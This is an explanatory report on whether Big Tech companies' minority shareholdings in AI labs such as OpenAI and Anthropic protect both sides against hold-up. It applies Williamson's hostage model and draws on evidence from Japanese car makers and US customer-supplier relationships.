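# Minority equity stakes as safeguards between Big Tech investors and AI labs

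## Minority stakes in AI labs and who holds them

A minority stake is a shareholding too small to control a company by votes alone. Several of the largest technology companies hold minority stakes in AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic. All of these shareholders also do business with the labs. Between them, they supply chips, rent out computing power and resell the labs' models to their own customers. Some also train competing models, as Google does with Gemini.

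A lab and a cloud company in this position both depend on and compete with each other, and they cannot write a contract for every contingency. Owning part of the lab might make the cloud company a safer partner. But any protection may come from the contracts, with the shares adding little.

### Why the two sides need protection

In the quarter ending 30 September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about 11% of its total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this is more than Microsoft made that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Such a promise, to buy a stated amount of cloud computing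 over a number of years, is called a compute commitment.

Under its purchase agreements and leases, Anthropic has to spend about $895.4 billion, almost entirely on computing power and related infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the pace of its third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.96 billion. The $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that pace.

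Agreements of this size run for years, and nobody can foresee which chips will be scarce in year four, how much computing power the next model will need, or which partner will have a competing product by then. Where the contract is vague or leaves something out, each side can act opportunistically, pursuing its own gain by breaking the terms or the spirit of the deal. The spirit matters as much as the terms because much damaging conduct would not break any clause that a court could enforce.

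The most important form of opportunism here is hold-up, in which one partner demands better terms after the other has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship. Suppose a lab spends a year fitting its training software to one cloud company's chips, so that moving elsewhere would cost it $3 billion in rewritten code and lost time. When the contract comes up for renewal, the cloud company can raise the bill by up to $3 billion and the lab will still stay, since leaving would cost more. The cloud company could also keep the price the same but ration supply, giving its own model-building team the newest chips while the lab waits. A contract that fixes only a total quantity may not forbid this.

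The lab can do the same to the cloud company. Suppose the cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre designed around the lab's needs, and could recover only $7 billion of that from other tenants. The lab can then threaten to move its models to another cloud unless it gets a discount, and any discount below $3 billion is cheaper for the cloud company than losing the tenant. Much of the harm comes before anyone makes a threat, because a company that expects one will build less, or build only what it could easily rent to somebody else, leaving both sides with less computing capacity than they would have wanted.

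Labs do spread their business among suppliers. Infobae reports that OpenAI may now work with other cloud providers. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Series H funding round in May, it listed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to processors in its Colossus data centres. It also described Claude as the first frontier model available on the three largest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, though Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner. Using several suppliers is not opportunistic if the contracts allow it, and it makes a lab's threat to leave more credible. It also protects the lab against hold-up without anyone owning a share, because the lab can respond to one supplier's price rise by moving work to the others, though only as fast as they have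 free capacity.

### What a share gives its owner

A share entitles its holder to a portion of the profits a company pays out, and of the price if the company is sold. Shares usually also carry votes, which holders use to elect directors and approve major decisions such as mergers. A large investor can negotiate for other rights, such as regular access to the company's accounts, an observer seat at board meetings, or a veto over a sale. Because a company can sell each of these rights separately, an investor's percentage of ownership is by itself a poor guide to its influence.

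Anthropic has almost completely separated shareholders' claim on the company's value from their right to vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Class A is ordinary stock with one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on value but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly what Anthropic calls strategic business partners.

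The other three classes carry voting rights but no claim on Anthropic's value. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds Class T, which lets it elect a majority of the directors (four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal). Class E goes to employees and carries votes only on certain matters. An investor could therefore buy every Class N share, a large part of Anthropic's value, without gaining the power to elect a director.

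An investor can also have a financial interest in a company before it owns shares. A convertible note is a loan that can be turned into shares on agreed terms. Until the lender converts it, the lender is a creditor and the note does not count towards its shareholding. The lender still gains when the shares rise, because the note gives it a right to them. Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, as Asianet Newsable reports from an amended version of the S-1. The Tech Portal attributes most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 to a non-cash charge on the notes.

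An ownership cap is a contractual limit on the share of a company that an investor may hold. Google's cap in Anthropic is 15%, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) describes, and Amazon also has a cap. Because a cap is contractual, the parties could agree to drop it, and the investor could then hold more of the company through the same class of stock.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns and may lawfully give up some profit for that purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It tells prospective investors that it must balance their financial interests against this purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Microsoft's stake is in OpenAI's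 public benefit corporation, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

### Who holds what

The most recent figures for Anthropic come from its November 2026 stock-market listing. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the advertised range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, with a first trade at $111.50, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the offer price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering.

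| Holder and lab | Date | Share of the lab | Votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | October 2025 | about 27% | Voting terms unstated; Microsoft gave up control that month | Windows Central; Infobae |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | June 2026 | 25% | Unstated | Infobae |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | September 2026 | 24% | Unstated | Infobae |
| Amazon in Anthropic | November 2026, after the listing | 14.7% (23.8% if all its notes converted) | None (Class N) | Asianet Newsable |
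| Google in Anthropic | November 2026, after the listing | 13.7% | None (Class N) | Asianet Newsable |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Late 2025 and November 2026 | Percentage unstated; $5 billion committed in 2025, plus part of the placement | Unstated | Fortune; The Tech Portal |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Late 2025 and November 2026 | Percentage unstated; $10 billion committed in 2025, plus part of the placement | Unstated | Fortune; The Tech Portal |

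Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen by about three percentage points in a year. Infobae reported the 2026 figures, citing the news site TechCrunch, which had read Microsoft's quarterly filing. Microsoft did not say why its stake fell most recently. The usual cause is dilution, in which a company issues new shares and an existing holder buys none, so the holder owns a smaller fraction of the total. If Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares, OpenAI would have had to issue about one new share for every eight existing ones to bring the stake from 27% down to 24%.

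The Anthropic percentages are based on the offering as planned a day before pricing. Anthropic then enlarged it from 825 million shares to about 980 million. With about 13 billion shares outstanding, the increase would lower Amazon's and Google's stakes by at most about 0.2 percentage points each.

More seriously, the table mixes two ways of counting shares. Microsoft's 27% was on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which treats rights to receive shares as if their holders had already used them. Amazon's 14.7% counts only existing shares, leaving out its own notes and Anthropic employees' options. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The second figure implies around 18 billion shares, of which Amazon would hold about 3.48 billion if its notes were converted. On a count closer to Microsoft's, Amazon's stake would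 therefore probably be between 17% and 20%. According to the filing, Amazon "has elected not to waive" its ownership cap, so its shareholding stays at the lower figure while the notes remain outstanding.

Anthropic's public offering valued the company at $1.1 trillion. Amazon and Google together own about a third of it if Amazon's notes are included, and more than a quarter if they are not, but neither has a vote. Amazon holds 33.9% of the non-voting Class N stock and Google holds 31.6%, which implies that Class N makes up about 43% of all Anthropic's stock and that other Class N holders own a further 15% of the company.

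Microsoft's and Nvidia's positions in Anthropic are harder to estimate. The $26 billion November placement helps only a little, because it represented about 2.4% of the company at the offer price and several buyers shared it. The Tech Portal names six buyers (AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC), while Asianet Newsable counts seven.

These stakes are a large share of the labs but a much smaller share of their holders' market value. At the prices Anthropic advertised before the listing, Amazon's 14.7% was worth $135 billion to $150 billion, which Asianet Newsable puts at about 5% of Amazon's market value. Google's stake came to 3.6% to 4% of Alphabet's. These proportions affect how far fear of damaging its own investment might restrain a shareholder.

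### Which way the stakes run

Every holding in the table is a one-way stake, in which a supplier owns part of a lab but the lab owns no part of the supplier. If Anthropic also owned part of Amazon, the two would have a cross-holding, and each would lose something when the other did badly. As it is, only Amazon loses money as a shareholder if it harms the other company, so whatever restrains Anthropic from harming Amazon has to come from its contracts or its need for computing power.

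The reports on these deals do not mention OpenAI or Anthropic owning shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Google or each other. But the reports did not survey what the labs own, so a lab could still hold a meaningful stake in another lab or in a supplier.

Unlike Amazon and Google, Microsoft has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it a common investor, a shareholder that owns parts of several competing firms. Its two stakes are probably very unequal, and it gains far more from a good year at OpenAI than from one at Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia would also be common investors if they hold shares in OpenAI, as would Google if it holds shares in SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's lab xAI. Anthropic's listing is also likely to add many common investors that are more passive. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index already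 own Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia.

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets technology companies' minority stakes in AI labs as hedges, which let a company profit from a lab even if its own models fall behind. This is plausible, and it suggests that a large stake may not be a safeguard, because the company profits from the lab's success whether or not it has treated the lab well. Siegler adds that the stakes stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. That is a guess about motive, and it overlooks the labs' own reasons for withholding votes.

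## How a shareholding can act as a hostage

A company can make itself a safer partner by offering what the economist Oliver Williamson called a hostage, something of value that it loses, in whole or part, if it behaves opportunistically. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) used the idea to explain how firms support deals that they cannot rely on courts to police, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) developed it further. Williamson's model concerns a buyer and a supplier, not shareholdings, but it implies that for a shareholding to act as a hostage, its owner would have to lose some or all of its value by behaving opportunistically.

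### A buyer that may walk away

In the model, a supplier can fill an order with general-purpose equipment, which it could also use for other customers, or with specialised equipment, which costs less overall but loses value if this buyer leaves. The supplier has to invest before anyone knows how much the goods will be worth to the buyer. Later the buyer learns their value and either confirms or cancels the order.

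Suppose delivery could turn out to be worth anything from zero to $100 million to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The supplier must spend an unrecoverable $10 million on specialised equipment. Filling the order costs another $30 million, which the supplier spends only if the buyer confirms. Competition between suppliers keeps the price where the supplier expects to break even.

If the buyer can cancel for free, that price is $50 million. The buyer then confirms half the time, and each time the supplier earns $20 million above its operating costs, just enough on average to pay for the equipment. But when delivery turns out to be worth $40 million, the buyer cancels an order that would have cost only $30 million to fill. Because of the high price, the buyer may also choose a supplier that charges $48 million and uses general-purpose equipment, even though the specialised equipment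 could have served it more cheaply.

Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage of $10 million, which the supplier receives if the buyer cancels. The supplier recovers its investment either way and can charge $40 million. The buyer now cancels only when delivery is worth less than $30 million. At $35 million, for example, it loses $5 million by taking delivery but $10 million by cancelling. Orders therefore go ahead exactly when delivery is worth more than it costs to produce, as they would if one firm owned both businesses.

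In Williamson's general result, the supplier breaks even at a price of p = v + (k − mαh)/(1 − m), where v is the operating cost, k the unrecoverable investment, h the hostage's value to the buyer, and α the fraction of h that the hostage is worth to the supplier. The highest possible value of delivery is set to 1, and the buyer cancels when delivery is worth less than m, which equals p − h. The outcome is efficient only if the hostage equals the investment (h = k) and the supplier values it in full (α = 1). The table applies the formula to the example.

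| Arrangement | Price | Chance of delivery | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | $50 million | 50% | $12.5 million |
| $10 million hostage, worth $10 million to the supplier | $40 million | 70% | $14.5 million |
| $10 million hostage, worth nothing to the supplier | about $45.5 million | about 64% | about $10.8 million |

The last row, in which the supplier cannot use the hostage, matters for shareholdings. The hostage still makes the buyer more reliable, so the price falls a little. But every cancellation destroys $10 million, and in this example the buyer would have done better to offer no hostage.

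### Why not simply post cash?

Although cash has the advantage of being worth the same to both sides, Williamson argued that it is a risky hostage because a supplier who stands to collect it has a reason to bring about the breach. The supplier could withhold information the buyer needs, or do only what the contract requires, until the buyer gives up. The buyer also cannot easily check what the supplier invested, so a supplier that spent $6 million but claimed to have spent $10 million would profit by seizing the hostage. Williamson thought the danger was greatest where the supplier could use its specialised equipment to enter the buyer's market. A cloud company that trains its own models is already in the lab's market, so a lab should be particularly wary of giving it a cash bond.

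One way to remove the receiver's temptation to keep a hostage is to offer something precious to the giver but worthless to the receiver. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and does better to offer the ugly one. He recommended this only where the hostage is used to tell good risks from bad. If the supplier fears a later breach, a hostage it does not value won't compensate it for its losses, so it charges a higher price to cover them.

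Each firm can also make investments that are useful mainly for dealing with the other, and keep them instead of handing anything over. Williamson calls this reciprocal exposure. In his example, two firms sell to each other at a price of 2, with production costs of 1. The goods may turn out to be worth 4 to the firm receiving them, slightly less than 2, or nothing. A firm that only buys will refuse goods worth slightly less than 2. A firm that also sells under the same deal will accept them, because refusing would lose it the profit of 1 on its own sales. Both firms stop trading only when the goods are worth nothing.

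This works best when the two sides have similar amounts at risk. If one side can easily turn its equipment to other work, it will want to stop trading while its partner still wants to continue.

Williamson applied the argument to Canadian oil refiners. Imperial supplied Shell with fuel in the Maritime provinces and received fuel from Shell in Montreal. Shell regarded its Montreal refinery as an investment in the Maritimes "by exchange". Canadian competition investigators thought swaps like this restricted competition. Williamson replied that they could protect both companies' investments, though he accepted that the same swap might do both.

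Even without a shareholding, a lab and its cloud supplier can each stand to lose a similar amount if they stop working together. Moving to other chips might cost the lab about as much as an empty purpose-built data centre would cost the cloud company. A shareholding is a useful safeguard only if it adds to these potential losses.

### How much a stake deters

Suppose an investor owns a fraction s of a lab and can take an action that earns it a private gain G elsewhere in its business but lowers the lab's value by D. The investor bears sD of that loss through its shares. If it cares only about money, the stake deters it only when sD is greater than G, which means the damage must be more than 1/s times the gain.

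For example, a cloud company with 14.7% of a lab could give the newest chips to its own model-building team instead of the lab. Suppose this earns the company $1 billion and reduces the lab's value by $5 billion. The company loses $735 million on its shares but is still $265 million ahead, while the lab's other owners lose almost $4.3 billion. If the lab's value fell by $10 billion, the company would lose $1.47 billion on its shares and would do better to leave the chips with the lab.

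| Stake | Size | Damage needed to deter $1 billion of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | $7.3 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, existing shares | 14.7% | $6.8 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, all notes converted | 23.8% | $4.2 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, September 2026 | 24% | $4.2 billion |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, October 2025 | 27% | $3.7 billion |

Amazon's unconverted notes belong in this calculation. The notes that Amazon and Google bought convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). With Anthropic's shares at $83 or more, the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. Amazon's right to repayment would limit its loss only if Anthropic lost more than nine-tenths of its value. Amazon therefore bears more than 14.7% of any damage.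 With the notes included, it bears 17% to 20%, so the damage would have to be five to six times the gain.

The condition is hard to meet in cases of hold-up. When a cloud company uses its bargaining power to charge a lab $3 billion more, the lab loses roughly what the cloud company gains, so D and G are about equal and sD is smaller than G for any stake below 100%. A cloud company with 14.7% of the lab would still keep about $2.56 billion of the $3 billion. The stake acts like a 14.7% tax on the price rise, making it less attractive but not preventing it.

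A minority stake can prevent waste, meaning conduct that costs the lab many times what it brings the investor. Cutting off the lab's chip supply halfway through an important training run might qualify. So might a price rise, if it frightened the lab into abandoning a project worth much more than the extra revenue. But the stake offers little protection against simple overcharging, which is the most obvious thing for a powerful supplier to do.

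The calculation also depends on someone at the investor weighing G against any loss on the lab's shares. The manager who allocates chips may be responsible for the cloud division's revenue, where G appears, while the loss would appear in the parent company's investment accounts. Unless senior management makes the cloud division take account of the shares, a stake large enough in theory to deter the company may have no effect on that manager's decision.

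### Which party the stake restrains

As far as has been reported, the labs own no shares in their suppliers, so these shareholdings restrain only the investor.

Japanese car makers similarly own small stakes in some of their parts suppliers. *Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (Ahmadjian and Oxley, 2006) interprets these stakes as hostages that the car maker gives to its suppliers, and finds that car makers held shares in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to them. By the same logic, Amazon's stake should reassure Anthropic about Amazon. It gives Amazon no such reassurance in return, and it leaves Amazon with more to lose if Anthropic is badly run.

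An investor that wants to restrain the lab needs another safeguard, which has traditionally been votes. Shareholders who can replace the directors can punish them for betraying a partner. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, and ordinary voting shares would not have given them control, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust keep it.

An investor can also release its funding in stages, as Amazon and Google are doing with part of their money for Anthropic. If the investor is free to withhold the next payment when the lab misbehaves, the lab stands to lose the difference between that payment and what it could raise elsewhere for the same shares. If an investor withholds $10 billion and the lab can sell the shares to others for 2% less, the lab loses about $200 million, which would hardly deter it from an act worth $1 billion. Staged funding therefore restrains a young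 lab with few other backers much more than one that has just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. It also stops restraining the lab once the investor has made the last payment.

A compute commitment that the lab cannot cancel is probably the strongest of these restraints. If a lab has promised to buy $50 billion of computing power and has used $20 billion of it, it still owes the other $30 billion if it leaves, less anything it can recover by reselling the capacity. This commitment closely resembles the hostage in Williamson's model, with the lab as the buyer, and should earn the lab a lower price for the same reason.

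Williamson's warning also applies to the commitment. A supplier that will be paid whatever happens can let service deteriorate to the minimum the contract allows, and the lab cannot threaten to leave. The more tightly a commitment binds the lab, the more the lab needs some restraint on the supplier. In principle, the supplier's shareholding could be that restraint, if poor service would cost the lab several times what it saves the supplier. The commitment also restrains the lab only as long as the lab can pay, so the promise that the supplier holds as a hostage may be worth very little if the lab goes bankrupt.

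### Value, durability and observability

Ahmadjian and Oxley argue that a hostage's robustness depends on its value, durability and observability. The party posting it must have enough to lose, must be unable to take it back before it is needed, and must know that others can see it. A stake like Amazon's, which is non-voting and will eventually be freely saleable on a stock exchange, does well on some of these tests and badly on others.

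Amazon holds 1.92 billion Class N shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, they are worth about $159 billion. Amazon would lose all of that only if Anthropic became worthless. The amount that matters for any particular decision is sD, Amazon's share of the damage from that decision, which can be small even when the whole stake is very large.

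The main weakness of this safeguard is that it may not last as long as the lab needs it. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon has to hold its shares for between six months and a year after the listing, but the lab may depend on its supplier for many years. Once that period ends, an investor planning to mistreat the lab could sell its shares first. Infobae explains that Class N stock, which has no votes, becomes ordinary voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The lack of votes therefore does not make the shares harder to sell or give that buyer a reason to demand a discount.

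The size of the stake does make a quick exit difficult. Amazon holds almost twice as many shares as were sold by Anthropic and its selling shareholders in the largest stock-market listing on record. Selling the whole stake would take time and probably push the price down, and investors would want to know why Amazon was leaving. The stake is therefore more durable than its legal terms alone would make it, though a gradual sale over two or three years could still leave a lab with much less protection than it had when it signed its contracts.

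A listing makes some investors' stakes easier to observe. Anyone can look up what Anthropic's shares are worth, and its prospectus lists Amazon and Google as large holders. The prospectus does not individually name companies that own less than 5% and are not selling, so outsiders know less about what Microsoft or Nvidia has at stake.

The size of the stake is easier to observe than the effect of the investor's conduct on its value. Infobae calculates that every dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. Between the offer price and the first trade, the price rose by $28.50, adding about $54 billion to the value of Amazon's holding. The $735 million loss in the chip example is only 38 cents a share, which neither Amazon's managers nor outsiders could distinguish from ordinary market movements. If traders do not know about the missing chips, the share price will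 not reflect the loss until the lab's results disappoint, and by then the investor may have sold.

Japanese car makers' stakes in their suppliers differ from Amazon's in ways that matter to how well a stake works as a hostage. In *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry*, Ahmadjian and Oxley found the Japanese stakes to be robust hostages because a company that buys shares in a supplier takes on strong social obligations towards it, and because the shares are difficult to sell. They add that Japanese publishers produce directories of who owns whom, and that a car maker can damage its own reputation by failing an affiliated supplier.

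Much of the hostage in Japan is therefore the car maker's reputation, which is why even a very small stake can work. If R is the investor's loss from a damaged reputation, the stake deters when G is less than sD + R, and R may be far larger than sD. An American cloud company's stake in an AI lab does not seem to carry a comparable obligation, and Siegler, for one, interprets such a stake as a hedge. Without that obligation, only sD restrains the investor.

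### What the lab receives if the investor misbehaves

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) explains that a hostage can change the incentives of the party that posts it, compensate the other party for a betrayal, and signal that the poster is reliable. He uses a simple game in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The second player may post a hostage beforehand, which changes their behaviour if the hostage is worth more to them than the gain from abusing the trust.

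This is the same condition as G < sD, except that Raub's player loses the whole hostage for any abuse, however minor, while a shareholder loses only in proportion to the damage. A stake therefore gives an investor little reason to avoid many small abuses, each of which costs the lab about as much as it earns the investor.

Raub's main example shows that a hostage can serve one of these functions without serving another. A university that spends heavily on a new professor wants to know that the professor will stay. The professor could sign a contract to repay some of the costs after leaving early, which gives the professor a reason to stay and the university some money if the professor leaves. Or the professor could buy a house nearby, which also makes leaving expensive but doesn't compensate the university.

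A shareholding is more like the house. If Amazon's conduct lowers Anthropic's value, Amazon's stake loses value, but Anthropic doesn't receive what Amazon loses and is left with the damage. Anthropic does have the money Amazon originally invested, but it keeps that money however Amazon behaves. In Williamson's model, α is therefore zero. The lack of compensation is a serious gap, because Raub reports that compensation strongly affected whether people trusted each other and cooperated in laboratory experiments.

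Shares are not a very good signal either. In Raub's model, a hostage distinguishes reliable partners from unreliable ones only when posting it is a smaller sacrifice for the reliable ones. Buying a house meets this condition because it is a bigger sacrifice for a professor who expects a job offer from another city than for one who does not. Buying shares in a promising lab mostly fails to meet it, because a cloud company can expect to profit from them whether it plans to treat the lab well or squeeze it. The price of $83 was between 16 and 40 times the prices at which Amazon's and Google's notes converted, so the investment would appeal to a company whatever its intentions.

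The two companies could not have known in 2023 how well their investments would do, so their early purchases showed confidence in Anthropic's prospects, but they were not a promise to be a fair supplier. An investor could signal that intention more clearly by agreeing not to sell its shares for ten years, because a company that expected to fall out with the lab would expect to lose more from such an agreement than one that did not.

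### Losing value and forfeiting shares

The penalty discussed so far is a fall in the market value of the investor's shares. With a forfeitable pledge, the investor instead agrees to hand over a set number of shares or sum of money if someone establishes that it has broken specified terms. Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic are reportedly ordinary investments, which can lose value but which the companies do not forfeit for bad behaviour.

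The loss of market value can punish conduct that violates the spirit of a deal but none of its clauses, and it doesn't require a court. The lab also has little reason to cause this loss deliberately, since its other owners would bear most of it.

A fall in the shareholding's market value also penalizes the investor without anyone having to decide to enforce a penalty. This avoids a problem raised in an online summary of Williamson's 1983 article, which dismisses his argument on the ground that a hostage works only if its holder would choose to keep it after a breach and return it otherwise. A lab holding a pledge might decide not to claim what it is owed, because it still needs chips from the company it would be suing.

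A pledge, by contrast, can be as large as the parties like, and it compensates the lab. In the chip example, the cloud company gained $1 billion and lost $735 million on its shares, leaving it $265 million ahead. If it also had to hand over $300 million of shares, misbehaving would leave it worse off. If the lab could prove a breach only half the time, the pledge would have to be worth more than $530 million.

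An investor will sensibly pledge only so much. Raub shows that a party may refuse to post a very valuable hostage if it could lose it through bad luck. A cloud company that missed a delivery date because a chip factory flooded, for example, would not want to forfeit $50 billion of shares. Ordinary shareholders accept the risk of losses that are not their fault because they also share in the gains, but a pledge offers the investor no such gain.

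A pledge also requires the parties to define a breach. They could specify how many chips the lab receives and when, and an auditor could check compliance. Hold-up at the end of a contract is much harder to cover, because a supplier that asks for $3 billion more when the old terms expire has not broken any promise. For a pledge to cover this, the companies would have to agree years in advance how to set the new price.

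## What minority stakes have done in other industries

Car makers, drug companies and governments held minority stakes in the businesses they dealt with long before cloud companies invested in AI labs. Some studies cover which partners receive these stakes, and others cover how the partners fare afterwards.

### Where companies choose to hold stakes

If companies use shareholdings as safeguards, these should be most common where one partner could easily exploit the other. Japanese car makers' stakes in their most vulnerable suppliers fit this pattern. Ahmadjian and Oxley found that where a car maker owned no shares in its suppliers, it bought more from those that devoted more of their capacity to it. They regard these purchases as a weaker safeguard than shares, suited to moderate risks. A car maker could cut its orders within months but would have had great difficulty selling its shares.

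Gary Pisano's *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989) found a similar pattern in biotechnology. Partners were more likely to add a shareholding to their contract when the collaboration involved new research or covered several projects. In both situations, partners can specify less in advance. Because Pisano studied which arrangement partners chose, his results suggest that they expected shares to help, but don't show whether shares did help.

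In *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) examined whether customers owned shares in their suppliers, using more than 10,000 US customer-supplier relationships from 1988 to 2001. Incomplete contracts and the difficulty of raising money on financial markets both helped explain which customers did. The second explanation has little to do with opportunism, because a customer may buy shares simply to fund a supplier that it understands better than banks and other investors do.

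These stakes are also rare, as Freeman (2023) notes in *Overlapping Ownership Along the Supply Chain*, citing Fee and colleagues. Freeman adds that they are costly and complex to set up, hard to sell, and subject to disclosure rules. Most companies that worry about hold-up must therefore manage it some other way or put up with it.

### Japanese suppliers in a slump

Car sales in Japan fell every year from 1992 to 1995. Car makers that needed fewer parts had to decide which suppliers' orders to cut, so Ahmadjian and Oxley could test whether the stakes affected those decisions. They studied 132 listed suppliers to 11 car makers, and drew most of their estimates from the 92 suppliers with complete records for 1984 to 1996.

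The stakes were mostly small. Toyota held shares in 54% of its suppliers in the sample, with a median stake of 9.1%. Honda held shares in 15% of its suppliers, with a median of 4.4%. Only eight of the 94 stakes reached 33.4%, the level at which a shareholder can veto board decisions.

In the slump years, suppliers without a car maker as a shareholder had sales about 2.9% lower than their other characteristics would predict. For suppliers with one, the shortfall was about 1.2%. Ahmadjian and Oxley correctly describe this as halving the damage, though the difference is less than two percentage points of sales.

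Ahmadjian and Oxley also found a disadvantage that offsets part of this benefit. When a car maker's sales changed by 10%, sales at the suppliers it partly owned changed by about 2.4%, compared with 1.5% at the others. They had predicted the opposite. The car makers seem to have kept their orders from unaffiliated suppliers fairly steady and used affiliated ones to absorb ordinary ups and downs.

Both effects apply in a slump. The estimates imply that in a slump year when a car maker's sales were 10% lower, sales fell by about 4.4% at an unaffiliated supplier and 3.6% at an affiliated one. The affiliated supplier's advantage would disappear if the car maker's sales were about 18% lower.

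The stakes made a much bigger difference to profits. Return on assets, which averaged 4.2% across the sample, fell during the slump by about 0.9 percentage points at unaffiliated suppliers and by at most 0.2 points at affiliated ones. That is about a fifth of usual profit for an unaffiliated supplier and a twentieth or less for an affiliated one.

Interviews with industry executives suggest that car makers sent engineers and managers to help struggling suppliers, pressed banks to give those suppliers better loans, and adjusted prices informally. One executive described asking a profitable supplier to hand over the equivalent of a price cut without changing the official price, a practice he said was illegal. A car maker that closely watches its suppliers' accounts can therefore take money from profitable suppliers as well as rescue weak ones.

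Over the whole period, the two groups of suppliers were about equally profitable. This counts against the idea that affiliated suppliers were simply buying insurance, which would have meant accepting lower average profits in exchange for steadier ones. It also gives no sign that car makers used their shares to squeeze suppliers' profits. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2013) discuss other explanations in *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance*, the published version of the study, including that affiliated suppliers had different capabilities or that car makers wanted to secure their supply of parts.

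A larger stake did not seem necessary for this protection. When Ahmadjian and Oxley replaced a yes-or-no measure of ownership with the percentage held, their results barely changed, and they found no sign that only suppliers with a controlling shareholder benefited. If car makers had protected suppliers to avoid losses on their shares, a 30% stake should have protected a supplier much better than a 3% stake. The results fit better with the idea that a stake identified a supplier the car maker felt obliged to help.

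### Stakes combined with a business relationship

In *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, Allen and Phillips (2000) studied 402 cases between 1980 and 1991 in which one American company bought at least 5% of another and kept the shares for at least two years. They excluded financial investors and any purchase that led to a merger within two years. The median stake was 14%, and in only one case did the two companies own stakes in each other.

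In 150 cases the two companies also had an alliance, joint venture or similar business tie, most often for research and product development. In the 21 days around the announcement, the share price of the company receiving the investment rose 9.1% more than expected from market movements when the companies had such a tie, and 5.5% more when they did not. The investing companies' shares did not gain significantly.

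Allen and Phillips then compared each company with others of similar size in its industry, from the year before the purchase to the third year after it. The table gives the median changes.

| Relationship with the purchaser | Operating cash flow relative to assets | Investment relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| No business tie | +2.1% | +13.3% |
| Business tie | +21.7% | +58.4% |
| Business tie, industry with high research and advertising spending | +36.4% | +68.0% |
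| Business tie, other industries | +3.0% | +42.7% |

A safeguard against hold-up would produce this pattern, because a company that trusts its partner should invest more, especially in research that would be worth little to anyone else. Most partners had bought new shares directly from the company, so Allen and Phillips also looked for signs that this money explained the improvement. They found that companies that had been short of cash did not improve more than the others.

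However, every company in the sample had a corporate shareholder, so the table shows only the effect of adding a business tie to a shareholding. A lab deciding whether to sell shares to its cloud supplier already has the business tie and needs to know what the shareholding would add. For that comparison, Allen and Phillips cite earlier research on alliances in general, which found an average share price gain of only 0.6% and no significant improvement in operating performance. This suggests that shareholdings help, but the earlier research covered different companies, whose alliances may have been less ambitious.

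Fee and colleagues compared customer-supplier relationships with and without shareholdings, which is closer to the comparison a lab would want. They found that relationships lasted significantly longer when the customer owned part of the supplier, and they interpret this as evidence that shares help bind the companies together. But a customer that already expects to need a supplier for ten years has more reason to buy its shares, so that expectation could explain both the stake and the long relationship.

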